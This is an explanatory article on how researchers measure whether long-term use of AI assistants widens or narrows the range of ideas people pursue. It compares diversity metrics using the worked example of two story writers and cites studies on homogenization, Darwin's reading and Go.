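# Measuring an assistant's effect on users' exploration across long-term use

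## What it means for an assistant to widen or narrow exploration

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot, that answers requests made in ordinary language. Many people now bring their ideas, drafts and questions to the same assistant for months or years, and researchers have begun to ask how this affects the range of ideas people pursue. Exploration here means pursuing ideas, topics or approaches that are new to the person. An assistant widens exploration if its user explores more than they would have without it, and narrows exploration if they explore less.

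Suppose a short-story writer starts planning her stories with an assistant in January. Nearly all of the ten stories she wrote in the previous six months were about family quarrels. The ten she writes by the end of June include ones about a shipwreck, a forged painting and a strike at a cannery. Her range appears to have widened, but she may have been tired of writing about families and would have changed subjects anyway. The assistant may also have given thousands of other writers the forged-painting plot, which could make writers' stories more alike as a group even as hers became more varied. If she had instead written all ten stories about the cannery, her exploration would look narrower, though that focus might have led to her best book.

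### Five levels of variety

Researchers can look for variety at five levels:

1. Within one response. The writer asks for ten plots, and the ten differ a lot or a little.
2. Within a session. Over an hour of back and forth she may roam, or she may settle on the first decent plot and polish it.
3. Within a person across sessions. Individual breadth is how varied one person's ideas are over a stated period, such as her half-year of stories.
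4. Between people. Collective diversity is how much the ideas of different people differ from one another, and homogenization is a fall in collective diversity.
5. In a population over time, where people join and leave while the measuring goes on.

A result at one level is weak evidence about the next. Charles Darwin's reading shows how results for a session and a longer period can differ. Murdock, Allen and DeDeo (2015), in *Exploration and Exploitation of Victorian Science in Darwin's Reading Notebooks*, located the full text of 665 books that Darwin listed between 1837 and 1860. They calculated how surprising each book's mix of topics was, given the book he had just finished and, separately, given everything earlier on the list. When Darwin took up barnacles in 1846, successive books became more alike, while his reading as a whole moved somewhat further from its past. Someone who observed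 him for a week would have reported narrowing, even though the whole notebook would have shown that he was entering a new subject.

A change across a population is also easy to mistake for a change in individual users. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through six months of 2024. How the population used the assistant changed a good deal in that time, but individual users changed very little. Most of the change came from newcomers with different habits.

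### Four people and eight ideas

Individual and group breadth can also move in opposite directions. Suppose four people each pursue two ideas that nobody else in the group pursues, making eight ideas in all. After they start using the same assistant, they all pursue the same four ideas. Each person now pursues twice as many ideas as before and would correctly say that the assistant broadened their thinking, but the group's total has fallen from eight to four.

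The example also works in reverse. Four people share the same four ideas, and an assistant helps each of them specialize in a different pair. Each person now has two ideas instead of four, but if the pairs are all new and don't overlap, the group has gone from four ideas to eight.

In a third case, each person keeps their own two ideas and adds the same two suggestions from the assistant. Everyone then pursues more ideas, and the group as a whole has more, but its members have become more alike because half of each person's ideas are now shared by all.

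| What happens | Ideas per person | Ideas in the group | Group total divided by ideas per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adopt the same four | 2 → 4 | 8 → 4 | 4 → 1 |
| Each specializes in a different new pair | 4 → 2 | 4 → 8 | 1 → 4 |
| All keep their own two and add the same two | 2 → 4 | 8 → 10 | 4 → 2.5 |

The last column comes from ecology, where researchers divide the number of species in a region by the average number at a single site. For four people, the ratio ranges from one, when they all explore the same things, to four, when nothing they explore overlaps. Blowes, McGill and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis reveals approximately balanced biotic differentiation and homogenization*, used this ratio to sort changes in 525 sets of wildlife records. They found every combination of local and regional change, including sites that gained species while their region lost them. The same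 calculation works for ideas, although ideas are harder to count than species. Researchers who study recommender systems, the programs that pick products or songs for a user, also keep the two scales separate. *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that high diversity for each individual does not imply high diversity overall, or vice versa.

The first row of the table is plausible for assistants because many people consult the same model, and several single-session experiments have found that groups converge. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (Mikeda, 2026) suggests that users might not notice the convergence because they can easily judge whether an idea is new to them, but nothing in a chat window prompts them to ask whether other people would have produced much the same thing. Mikeda based this explanation on other people's studies and did not test it.

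### Suggested, considered and pursued

Most ideas an assistant suggests never become finished stories. An idea is suggested when it appears in a reply, considered when the person gives it some thought, for instance by asking a follow-up question, and pursued when the person puts work into it. The story writer might receive sixty plots in six months, consider nine and write four. Counting the sixty plots measures only what the assistant did. An assistant can show a person many more ideas while the person pursues fewer new ones than before, perhaps because the first plot on each list is good enough.

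Darwin kept separate lists of "books to be read" and "books read", and Murdock and colleagues analyzed only the books he read because they wanted to study the space he had actually explored. Chat records rarely allow this division, because they show what the writer asked and what the assistant answered but usually omit what she did after closing the chat.

An assistant's effect also depends on which part of the work it does. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) divided creative work into coming up with ideas, drafting and finalizing, and varied who did each. In one arrangement, the assistant supplied the ideas and the human wrote from them. In another, the human came up with the ideas and wrote a draft, which the assistant finalized. Help with finalizing can make two people's prose more alike while each still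 pursues their own idea, so a measure based only on the final text may not distinguish similar prose from similar ideas.

The range of ideas a user explores is also easily confused with the range of tasks. Hicke and Tomlinson had a language model assign each Copilot conversation one of nine purposes, such as summarizing, and one of thirty subject areas. Users covered roughly 10 to 30% fewer distinct purposes and areas in the last quarter of their time on the service than in the first, which Hicke and Tomlinson describe as a shift from exploration to exploitation. Those users were exploring fewer of the things an assistant is good for. Someone who asks only for story plots all year has one purpose and one subject area, but may have pursued forty unrelated ideas. Someone else might use the assistant for recipes, spreadsheets and complaint letters without pursuing any new ideas.

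### Telling two ideas apart

This counting requires deciding when two ideas are the same. For large collections, researchers usually do this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), for example, turns each of 400 product ideas into 512 numbers, which it treats as a position in space. Researchers usually measure closeness with cosine similarity, which compares the directions in which two lists of numbers point. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, which researchers interpret as meaning that the texts are unrelated.

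In one task, Nguyen and colleagues asked for explanations of why the stars might be disappearing one by one. Three of the model's answers were a drifting sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of dark-matter organisms and a living wave of dark matter. Three of the human answers were an artist erasing an illusion, a passing cloud and aliens draining the stars' energy. A useful embedding should place the model's three answers close together and the human ones farther apart.

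Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, asked people whether the two responses in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Embedding distance correlated with those judgments at about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with about 0.65 for a comparison of vocabulary. On questions with a single right answer, the correlation for embedding distance fell to 0.43. The study had only 22 annotators, and it tested pairs of answers to the same prompt, which is easier than deciding whether a story written in June develops the same idea as one written in February.

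Many experiments avoid part of the difficulty by using a task with short answers. In the alternative-uses task, a standard test in the psychology of creativity, a person has a few minutes to list unusual uses for an ordinary object such as a brick. Scorers then count the uses and the different kinds of use, and assess how rare each use is among other people's lists. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that Lee and Chung used a similar task, in which people repurposed household items with or without ChatGPT. Such tasks are easy to repeat and have no correct answer. But participants don't act on their ideas, so the tasks measure only what people come up with on request, which is far from measuring the ideas they pursue.

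### Why exploration falls anyway

Exploitation, the opposite of exploration, means going back to what has already worked. When the writer spends an hour on an unfamiliar subject, she has one less hour for a subject she handles well, and she cannot know in advance which will turn out better. Theorists study this trade-off with the multi-armed bandit, an imaginary row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The player earns something from each pull and learns about that machine, but not about the others.

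Ding, Feng and Rong (2022), in *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation*, had people play such games for money. In the main experiment 123 students chose repeatedly between two options, and on average they took the one with the better record so far 64.7% of the time. They did so more often in the second half of the game, and more often when the gap between the two records was wide. Ding and colleagues describe this behavior with a score for each option, of which the player picks the highest:

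score = average reward so far + random shock ÷ (number of times tried + 1)^α

The random shock produces exploration by making the player occasionally choose an option with a poor record. The shock shrinks as the player gains experience with that option, and α sets how fast. If α is too large, the player settles early on an option that may be the wrong one, and if it is too small, they keep sampling a bad option long after they have enough evidence to drop it. The participants explored for too long and would have earned more by narrowing sooner.

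Even without an assistant, a sensible person will often explore less as they learn. But Darwin's reading became more exploratory as he approached *The Origin of Species*, against the usual prediction, although he may have done his early exploring before the notebooks begin. The value of a writer's subjects can also change over time, unlike a slot machine's fixed payouts. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) reports that experiments on people have found no general-purpose best solution to the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. So there is no standard curve for judging whether one person's exploration over a year was too narrow.

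A decline or rise in exploration during assistant use is therefore not evidence of harm or benefit until someone shows what would have happened without the assistant. The choice of comparison also matters. Murdock and colleagues compared the order of Darwin's reading with 1,000 random reorderings of the same books, which shows that his order was more focused than chance but not what he would have read in other circumstances. Comparing users with non-users can mislead because the two groups may already differ. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) examined five years of records from an online chess site and found that players who had an AI analyze their games seemed to improve more. But more motivated players were the ones who asked for the analysis, and the average gain disappeared once the study accounted for this. Similarly, curious people, who already have wide interests, may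 adopt assistants early.

Two reasonable comparisons can disagree about whether a system widens or narrows exploration, even in a computer simulation, where nobody chooses for themselves. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners who followed a recommender system to varying degrees. At the end of the run, those who followed it more could show more varied consumption. But with the level of reliance held fixed, each individual's consumption became less varied over time. Publishing only one of these results would be misleading.

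### When narrowing is welcome

The strongest reason to value breadth is that a group searching for a good solution needs candidates that its members found independently. If they agree early, they lose that variety before anyone has compared the candidates. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) applies this argument to writers who use AI, and adds that individuals have little incentive to hold back, because help with ideas is attractive to the average writer even where it reduces the variety that the group depends on.

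Exploring more widely can hurt a person's results as well as help them, and both effects can be measured in the game of Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They counted a move as new if it departed from every earlier recorded game, which is a stricter test than being new to the player. Before the program AlphaGo defeated a world champion in 2016, new moves were on average clearly worse than familiar ones. Afterwards, players made new moves earlier in the game, and most of the gap in quality disappeared. Players made new moves earlier even when the count included only those that differed from a strong program's choice, so copying cannot be the whole explanation. The study suggests that AI widened what experts try, though it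 compares play before and after AlphaGo without a group of professionals unaffected by AI.

Convergence can also mean that the assistant has succeeded. If the story writer asks what year a real cannery strike took place, she wants the same answer everyone else gets. In Jain and colleagues' classification of requests, a sum should have one answer, though the explanations may vary, but requests for a joke shouldn't always produce the same kind of joke. Groups, too, can have more variety than they can use. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) sets a goal of enough diversity to keep exploration going without the friction that too much causes.

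Narrowing can also be part of doing good work. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, traced the output of 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. Before a run of their most successful work, people's styles or topics were more varied than chance would predict, and during it they were more focused. When exploration was followed by focus, the chance that such a run would begin was higher than the baseline by 20.5% for artists, 13.8% for directors and 19.2% for scientists. The chance was lower than the baseline when people explored without later focusing or focused without exploring first. These are correlations in the careers of people successful enough to leave a record, so they do not prove that the sequence causes success, but they suggest that timing matters at least as much as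 the amount of breadth. A writer who settles on the cannery in June after trying five other subjects has a basis for the choice that a writer who accepted the assistant's first plot in January lacks, even if both spend the rest of the year on the same strike.

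## How exploration can be measured from a record of ideas

Imagine the short-story writer records her sessions with the assistant. She has six a month, each on one story idea. In the first month she works on six different ideas: a fight over a will (A), a wedding that splits two families (B), brothers who fall out over a shop (C), a shipwreck (D), a forged painting (E) and a strike at a cannery (F). In the second month she returns to the will three times, the wedding twice and the shop once.

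A second writer has the same first month. He then drops all six ideas and spends three sessions on a mutiny (G), two on a stowaway (H) and one on a lighthouse keeper (I).

| | Month one | Month two |
|---|---|---|
| First writer | A, B, C, D, E, F | A, A, A, B, B, C |
| Second writer | A, B, C, D, E, F | G, G, G, H, H, I |

She has returned to familiar material and he has left it behind, yet several standard measures give them identical scores.

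### Counting ideas

The simplest measure is the number of distinct ideas in a period. This number falls from six to three for both writers. The count doesn't reflect how people divide their time among ideas. Someone who spent 99 sessions on the will and one on the shipwreck would score two, the same as someone who spent 50 on each.

Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, takes the division of time into account:

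H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of sessions that went to idea i. In month one every share is 1/6, which gives an entropy of 1.79. In month two the shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the entropy is 1.01. Few readers could say what a drop from 1.79 to 1.01 amounts to, so researchers often convert entropy into the effective number of ideas, which is the number of equally common ideas that would give the same entropy:

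effective number of ideas = e^H

The effective number of ideas falls from 6 to about 2.75 for both writers. It is a little under three because they gave their three ideas unequal time, and it is the same for both because the formula uses only the shares of time, not which ideas they belong to. A third writer who worked through A to F again in month two would stay at 6 without having explored at all. The effective number is a good measure of individual breadth within a window of time, but it doesn't reflect what the person did before that window.

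Entropy is calculated by counting ideas from a list. Without a list, researchers can divide the embedding space into regions and count the texts in each. In *Directed Diversity*, Cox, Wang and colleagues (2021) reduced 512-dimensional embeddings to two dimensions and laid a five-by-five grid over the result. They point out that a different grid would give a different entropy. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) groups similar texts into clusters and divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of clusters, so the highest possible score is 1.

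### When one person leaves more data than another

Heavy users tend to show more distinct ideas simply because the record contains more of their work. A light user who had only three sessions in month two, one each on A, B and C, has a count of three. The first writer has the same count from six sessions.

Rarefaction removes this advantage by comparing people at equal sample sizes. The researcher calculates how many distinct ideas a random subset of the sessions would contain on average:

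expected distinct ideas in n sessions = Σ [1 − C(N − Nᵢ, n) ÷ C(N, n)]

N is the person's total number of sessions, Nᵢ is the number spent on idea i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are 20 ways to choose three sessions out of six. In month one, every set of three contains three different ideas. In the first writer's second month, A appears in 19 of the 20 sets, B in 16 and C in 10, so the average is 45 ÷ 20, or 2.25 distinct ideas per set. The light user's three sessions contain 3 distinct ideas, so she was spreading her work more widely than the raw counts suggested.

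The effective number of ideas needs the same care, since six sessions cannot yield an effective number above six. In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) drew equal-sized samples of human and model ideas before calculating their human-relative diversity ratio, and used rarefaction to find how many ideas they needed for the scores to stabilize.

Rarefaction reduces every record to the size of the smallest one, and rare ideas are the most likely to be lost. The first writer's single session on C has only an even chance of appearing in a sample of three, yet a single session on something unusual may be exactly what a study of exploration is meant to detect. Rarefaction also can't recover anything that happened outside the record. If the light user developed four more plots in a paper notebook, her score is still 3.

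### New ideas and returns

The new-idea rate separates the two writers at once:

new-idea rate = distinct ideas in the period that the person had never pursued before ÷ distinct ideas in the period

In month two, the new-idea rate is 0 out of 3 for the first writer and 3 out of 3 for the second. The effective number measures how widely each writer spread their work within the month, while the new-idea rate measures how much of that work differed from their earlier work. A study that reports only one of these measures can miss the change it was designed to detect.

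The mutiny counts as new to the second writer even though many people had already written about mutinies. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) uses the word "innovation" only for things that are new to everyone.

The new-idea rate depends heavily on where the record begins. All six ideas in month one would appear new, though the first writer may have been thinking about the cannery strike for years. A researcher can reduce this problem by treating the first months as background and calculating the rate only for later months. Comparisons between people also need histories of similar length, because someone with five years of records has had more chances to pursue any given idea than someone with five months.

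The revisit rate is the share of sessions in which a person works on an idea from an earlier session. In month two, it is 6 out of 6 for the first writer and 3 out of 6 for the second, who returned twice to the mutiny and once to the stowaway. A high revisit rate can mean that someone is reusing old ideas or that they are still developing recent ones. For example, a writer who takes every new idea through four drafts, one per session, has a revisit rate of 75% but may never stop exploring. Counting returns to ideas from earlier months separately helps distinguish these cases. That count is 6 out of 6 for the first writer and 0 out of 6 for the second.

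Jaccard distance, a common measure of how much two sets differ, is a poor substitute for either rate. It is the share of all the items in two sets that appear in only one of them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, calculated it between pairs of conversations, and the same formula can compare months. The second writer's two months share none of their nine ideas, which gives a distance of 1. The first writer's share three of six, which gives 0.5. That looks like a fair amount of change, but all of it comes from dropping D, E and F rather than from adding new ideas.

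### The curve of distinct ideas

Another approach is to plot the number of distinct ideas so far against the number of sessions so far. For many kinds of sequence the curve approximately follows Heaps' law:

D(N) ∝ N^γ

In Heaps' law, D(N) is the number of distinct items among the first N, and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how quickly new ones appear. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws* (2018) illustrates the law with the words of a text. Nearly every word is new at first, so the curve is almost a straight line. Later it bends, and γ settles at about 0.45 for that text. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013) applies the law to sequences of songs, wiki pages and tags, and notes that the rate of new items falls as the sequence grows.

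With a γ of 0.45, a person would meet new ideas at session 100 at about 28% of the rate at session 10. A fall in this rate between an assistant user's first month and their twelfth is therefore weak evidence that the assistant reduced exploration, unless the rate falls less for people without an assistant over the same number of sessions.

After six sessions, both writers have six distinct ideas. After twelve, she still has six and he has nine. His curve is rising half as fast as in the first month, and an exponent fitted to his two points would be about 0.58. That figure is weak evidence, because twelve sessions may well fall in the early, nearly straight part of the curve, and in short records almost anyone seems to keep exploring at a steady rate.

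The curve also doesn't count new combinations of old ideas. If the first writer set the fight over the will aboard the sinking ship, her total would stay at six. *The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (2023) adds a second curve for pairs of items that appear together for the first time, which can keep rising after the first curve has flattened.

### Distances between ideas

All the measures so far treat two ideas as either the same or different. With embeddings, researchers can also measure how different two ideas are, usually with cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the distance is 1 between any two of the writers' ideas, meaning they are unrelated, and 0 between two sessions on the same idea.

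Mean pairwise distance is the average over every possible pair:

mean pairwise distance = 2 ÷ (n(n − 1)) × Σ dᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs i < j

Six sessions make 15 pairs. In month one, the sessions in every pair are a distance of 1 apart, so the mean distance is 1. In month two, four pairs have both sessions on the same idea and so a distance of 0, which lowers the mean to 11/15, or about 0.73, for both writers.

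The mean distance between pairs of ideas is the most popular embedding measure, but it has a serious weakness, which Cox and colleagues describe as insensitivity to tight clusters. Someone who spends three sessions on idea A and three on idea F scores 0.6, because 9 of the 15 pairs of sessions are 1 apart and the rest are 0 apart. Someone with six different ideas, each 0.6 from all the others, also scores 0.6. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) uses the median distance instead and checks it against the mean. The median is worse in this example, because the person with two ideas scores 1 and the person with six scores 0.6.

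Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, systematically tested 21 such measures. Following earlier work outside computing, they divided diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items fall among them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). They then built sets of 10,000 artificial points or Wikipedia sentences that differed in only one of these, and checked whether each measure put the sets in the right order. Mean pairwise distance did about half as well on the Wikipedia sentences as on the artificial points, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Graph entropy, which is based on how evenly each item's distances to all the others are spread, performed best overall, but no measure responded to only one component. The ranking may not hold for one person's record, which might contain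 forty ideas instead of 10,000 sentences, and some results changed with the embedding model.

Nearest-neighbor distance, the average distance from each item to the closest other item, distinguishes the two people who tied at 0.6. It is 0.6 for the person with six ideas and 0 for the person who alternates between A and F. But it drops to 0 for anyone who returns to every idea at least once, however many ideas they have. On a record with many revisits, it is useful only after the researcher removes the repeats.

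The centroid is the average of all the embeddings, and the mean squared distance to it measures how widely a person's ideas spread. If all the embeddings have a length of 1, this figure is 0.83 in month one and 0.61 in month two, again for both writers. Cox and colleagues used the distance from the centroid within which 90% of the items fall, which reduces the influence of a few extreme ones. The centroid can lie where the person has no ideas, such as halfway between family quarrels and shipwrecks. A variant instead uses the medoid, the item with the smallest average distance to the rest.

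The centroid can also show change over time. Between the two months, the first writer's centroid moves a squared distance of 0.22, and the second's moves 0.56. This is one of the few embedding measures that separate the two writers, but it would fail for someone who branched out equally in all directions, because their centroid would not move.

A minimum spanning tree connects all the items using the shortest possible total length of line. The usual score is the average length of a link. In month one, five links of length 1 connect the six sessions, so the average is 1. In month two, three of the five links join sessions on the same idea and have length 0, so the average is 0.4. The person who alternates between A and F scores 0.2, well below the 0.6 of the person with six moderately different ideas. Su and colleagues recommend the total length of the tree for detecting variety and disparity,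 but the total grows with the number of items, so it cannot be compared across records of different sizes. The average has a different fault, because it would fall if the first writer added a seventh idea that closely resembled the will story, even though she had given up none of her earlier ideas.

The Vendi score combines distances with the effective number of ideas. It is calculated from a table of the similarity between every pair of items. The table's eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1, are treated as shares, and the score is e raised to the entropy of those shares. When different ideas are unrelated, the Vendi score equals the ordinary effective number, which is 2.75 in month two. Similar ideas count for less, so two ideas with a similarity of 0.8 count as about 1.4. Su and colleagues name the Vendi score as their second choice when a researcher has no particular component of diversity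 in mind.

### Forward flow

Forward flow is a measure from the psychology of creativity that depends on the order of ideas. To calculate it for a sequence of words, a researcher takes each word's average distance from all the words before it and then averages the results, according to *Computational analyses of the topics, sentiments, literariness, creativity and beauty of texts* (2022), which credits the measure to Gray and others. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026) reports from earlier experiments that creative people tend to make larger leaps between associations and to switch more flexibly among categories, so psychologists expect them to score higher on forward flow.

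The first writer's second month, taken alone, has a forward flow of 0.55. If she had worked on the same ideas in the order A, B, A, C, A, B, it would have been 0.76. This sensitivity to order is useful in a short task, where jumping back and forth partly reflects how a person is thinking. Over months, the order may reflect little more than whether she finishes one draft before starting another.

Forward flow has a bigger problem with long records. If the calculation for month two includes all the sessions from month one, the first writer scores 0.80 and the second 0.92. The first writer scores that high without pursuing anything new, because a return to the will story is still far from the shipwreck, the painting and the strike. The longer the history, the less any single return lowers the average. A better measure for a long record is the distance from each session to the nearest earlier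 one. That distance is 0 in all six of the first writer's sessions, and 1 each time the second writer starts on G, H or I.

Design researchers have measured how ideas change within a moving window rather than over a long history. *Dynamic semantic networks for exploration of creative thinking* (2025) analyzed recorded design reviews using WordNet, a database of words and their meanings, to track whether the ideas under discussion were moving apart or together. It found that divergence predicted which ideas succeeded, but the conversations lasted only an hour or so. A window covering half a year of work would include many separate projects, and ideas could move apart in it just because one project ended and another began.

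### Categories and trees of concepts

In the alternative-uses task, psychologists call the number of uses fluency, the number of different kinds flexibility, and the rarity of the uses originality. Ashkinaze and colleagues list a fourth score, elaboration, for how much detail the person adds. They could not measure fluency or flexibility, which require several ideas from each person, because they asked for only one idea at a time. Questionnaires such as the Creativity Support Index record people's experience of a tool and cannot replace such counts.

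Flexibility corresponds to what Su and colleagues call variety. In month one, the first writer's stories cover four categories: family (A, B and C), the sea (D), crime (E) and work (F). In month two she has only family stories, so her flexibility falls to 1. The second writer's also falls to 1, because the mutiny, the stowaway and the lighthouse keeper are all sea stories.

A tree of concepts uses ideas and categories together. Its narrowest concepts sit at the ends of the branches, and broader groups contain them. Qiu and colleagues built such a tree from 5.4 million concepts that a language model had extracted from a year of ChatGPT conversations. They objected that ordinary entropy treats closely related concepts as if they had nothing in common, and proposed lineage diversity instead:

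lineage diversity = 1 − log(average of |T| ÷ |Tᵤᵥ|) ÷ log |T|

|T| is the number of concepts in the whole tree. For two concepts u and v drawn at random from a person's record, |Tᵤᵥ| is the number of concepts in the smallest group that contains both. If u and v are the same concept, that group has one member. If they have nothing in common below the top of the tree, the group is the whole tree. The score is 0 when every draw gives the same concept and 1 when every pair is unrelated.

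In a toy tree with only the nine story ideas, grouped as above, the first writer's lineage diversity falls from 0.55 to 0.24. If she had spent month two on the will, the shipwreck and the strike in the same proportions, her effective number of ideas would still have been 2.75, but her lineage diversity would have been 0.36, because those three stories come from different branches. The second writer scores 0.28, and he is slightly ahead of the first writer only because the tree happens to contain four sea stories and three family stories. The score therefore depends partly on how finely the tree's builder divided each subject. Like the other measures of a single window, it also does not show that all of the second writer's ideas were new.

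### Who draws the boundaries

Both writers' scores depend on how finely the researcher labels ideas, such as whether a mutiny and a shipwreck count as different ones. If both are labelled "sea story", the second writer had already used that idea in month one, and his new-idea rate for month two drops from 100% to 0. With very fine labels, the first writer's three sessions on the will could count as three ideas (a forged signature, a missing heir and a spiteful lawyer), and her rate would rise sharply. A researcher who was free to choose the labels afterwards could get either result.

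In a study by Cox and colleagues, the result depended on how finely ideas were grouped. The researchers asked people to write messages that would motivate others to exercise, and gave some writers randomly chosen phrases as inspiration. They sorted the messages into 239 narrow categories, then merged those into 53 themes. Compared with no phrases, the random phrases made messages more original when judged by category but less original when judged by theme. Cox and colleagues suggest that the phrases may have led people to fixate on fewer broad ideas while varying the details.

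As precautions, researchers can settle the labels before they know who used an assistant and report results at two levels of detail. Some ideas will still be hard to classify. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* discusses an adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop stand that are close together in its map of student product ideas. Whether they count as two ideas or one depends on whether the researcher cares about the object or the problem it solves.

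Using a language model to label ideas makes the labels more uniform, but they can still be wrong. Qiu and colleagues told their model to have "a low bar for inclusion" and to list concepts related to each message as well as those it mentioned. Their instructions include a sample conversation in which a user asks what reality shifting is and whether any government has studied it. The sample answer lists "conspiracy theory" and "spirituality" as related concepts, though the user mentioned neither. Qiu and colleagues listed inferred concepts separately from explicit ones, so researchers can leave them out.

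### Wording mistaken for ideas

Embeddings don't require hand-drawn categories, but they respond to how people write as well as what they write about. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gives an example of two responses with an embedding similarity of 0.852 that people judged only moderately similar in meaning and very different in form. *StructSim* (2026) raises the concern that embeddings may struggle with ideas that work the same way but are worded differently, or that are worded similarly but work differently. Over time, essays can also become more varied in their wording while their concepts converge.

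*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that measured similarity depends on text length. Liu had earlier found that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022, relative to their previous trend, while liberals' comments changed much less. From the same 6 million comments, Liu and Shu took 20,000 long ones and cut each to its first 10 words, then its first 20, and so on up to 150. The average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 as the excerpts got longer. That rise was eight times the change in the original finding, although the comments and their authors were the same at every length. Liu and Shu then replaced every comment in a large sample with a random one of about the same length. This removed any connection with topic, date or politics, but 81% of the difference between conservatives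 and liberals remained.

The conservatives' comments had actually shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. When Liu and Shu compared only comments of similar length, they could no longer distinguish the difference from chance. The original study used an embedding model that had not been trained to compare sentences, but using one that has been doesn't always fix the problem. Of two such models, one was nearly unaffected by length and the other was strongly affected.

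This matters for long-term use because people may well write shorter or longer requests as they get used to an assistant, and that change could show up in an embedding measure as a narrowing of their ideas. Liu and Shu's random replacement test takes very little effort to run, and any study of this kind should include it. They also warn against a popular correction, in which researchers subtract the average embedding and rescale the resulting vectors to a standard length. In an experiment where AI suggestions had made short stories more alike, this correction made the stories appear more varied.

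Embeddings are still useful despite these problems. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* reports that a language model's product ideas were more alike than students' ideas. To check whether style was responsible, the researchers had a language model rephrase all 400 ideas and measured them again. Between 80 and 90% of the gap remained, so most of it came from the ideas rather than their style. Other studies strip out wording before measuring similarity. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) compares keywords instead of full texts, and Azad and Baten compared summaries of stories' plots. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that researchers should also calibrate their similarity thresholds against human judgments, and that until they do, claims that models converge above some threshold are "about geometry, not about ideas".

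### Whose ideas are in the record

A chat record contains text from both the user and the assistant, and the assistant usually writes far more. In Qiu and colleagues' sample conversation about reality shifting, the user explicitly mentions two concepts, while the assistant mentions 26, including meditation, medicine and economics. A researcher who pooled the two would overestimate the range of ideas the user raised. Qiu and colleagues avoided this by extracting concepts from each side separately.

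Separating the user's messages from the assistant's does not always show whose ideas they contain. The story writer might type "let's go with the third one" and spend the next month on the forged-painting plot the assistant suggested. She is pursuing the idea, though her own words contain no trace of it. She might also paste the assistant's outline into her next message, where it would look like her own writing. The new-idea rate should count the forged painting as hers no matter who thought of it first, but judging the assistant's influence also requires knowing where the idea came from.

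Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how much AI examples influenced a person's idea by comparing the idea with every AI example the person had seen and taking the highest similarity. They used the highest rather than the average because an inspired person probably drew on a single example. The same calculation could identify ideas in a long record that resemble the assistant's earlier suggestions, though an idea may also resemble a suggestion because the user described the idea to the assistant first.

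### Matching measures to levels

The table gives each measure's scores for the two writers and the level of variety it suits best. The scores assume a distance of 1 between unrelated ideas. Researchers can also use most of the measures at other levels.

| Measure | Month one, both writers | Month two, first writer | Month two, second writer | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas | 6 | 3 | 3 | Within a session |
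| Distinct ideas in three random sessions (rarefaction) | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | Within a person across sessions |
| Effective number of ideas | 6 | 2.75 | 2.75 | Within a person across sessions |
| New-idea rate | Unknown | 0% | 100% | Within a person across sessions |
| Revisit rate | Unknown | 100% | 50% | Within a person across sessions |
| Distinct ideas to date (Heaps' law) | 6 | 6 | 9 | Within a person across sessions |
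| Mean pairwise distance | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | Between people |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | Within one response |
| Mean squared distance to the centroid | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.61 | Between people |
| Squared movement of the centroid since month one | – | 0.22 | 0.56 | Within a person across sessions |
| Average link in the minimum spanning tree | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Between people |
| Vendi score | 6 | 2.75 | 2.75 | Between people |
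| Forward flow, including earlier sessions | 1 | 0.80 | 0.92 | Within a session |
| Flexibility (number of categories) | 4 | 1 | 1 | Within a session |
| Lineage diversity | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.28 | In a population over time |

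## Tests of the model alone

The easiest way to study how varied an assistant's answers are is to test the model without users. A researcher sends the model the same prompt many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and measures how much the answers differ. The resulting score is a single-response diversity metric.

Such a score means little without human answers to the same prompt, because people repeat one another too. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* describes asking 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 604 compared time to a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so that figure alone cannot show that models are less varied than people. The researchers tried to collect human answers online but discarded the responses because they suspected AI had written most of them.

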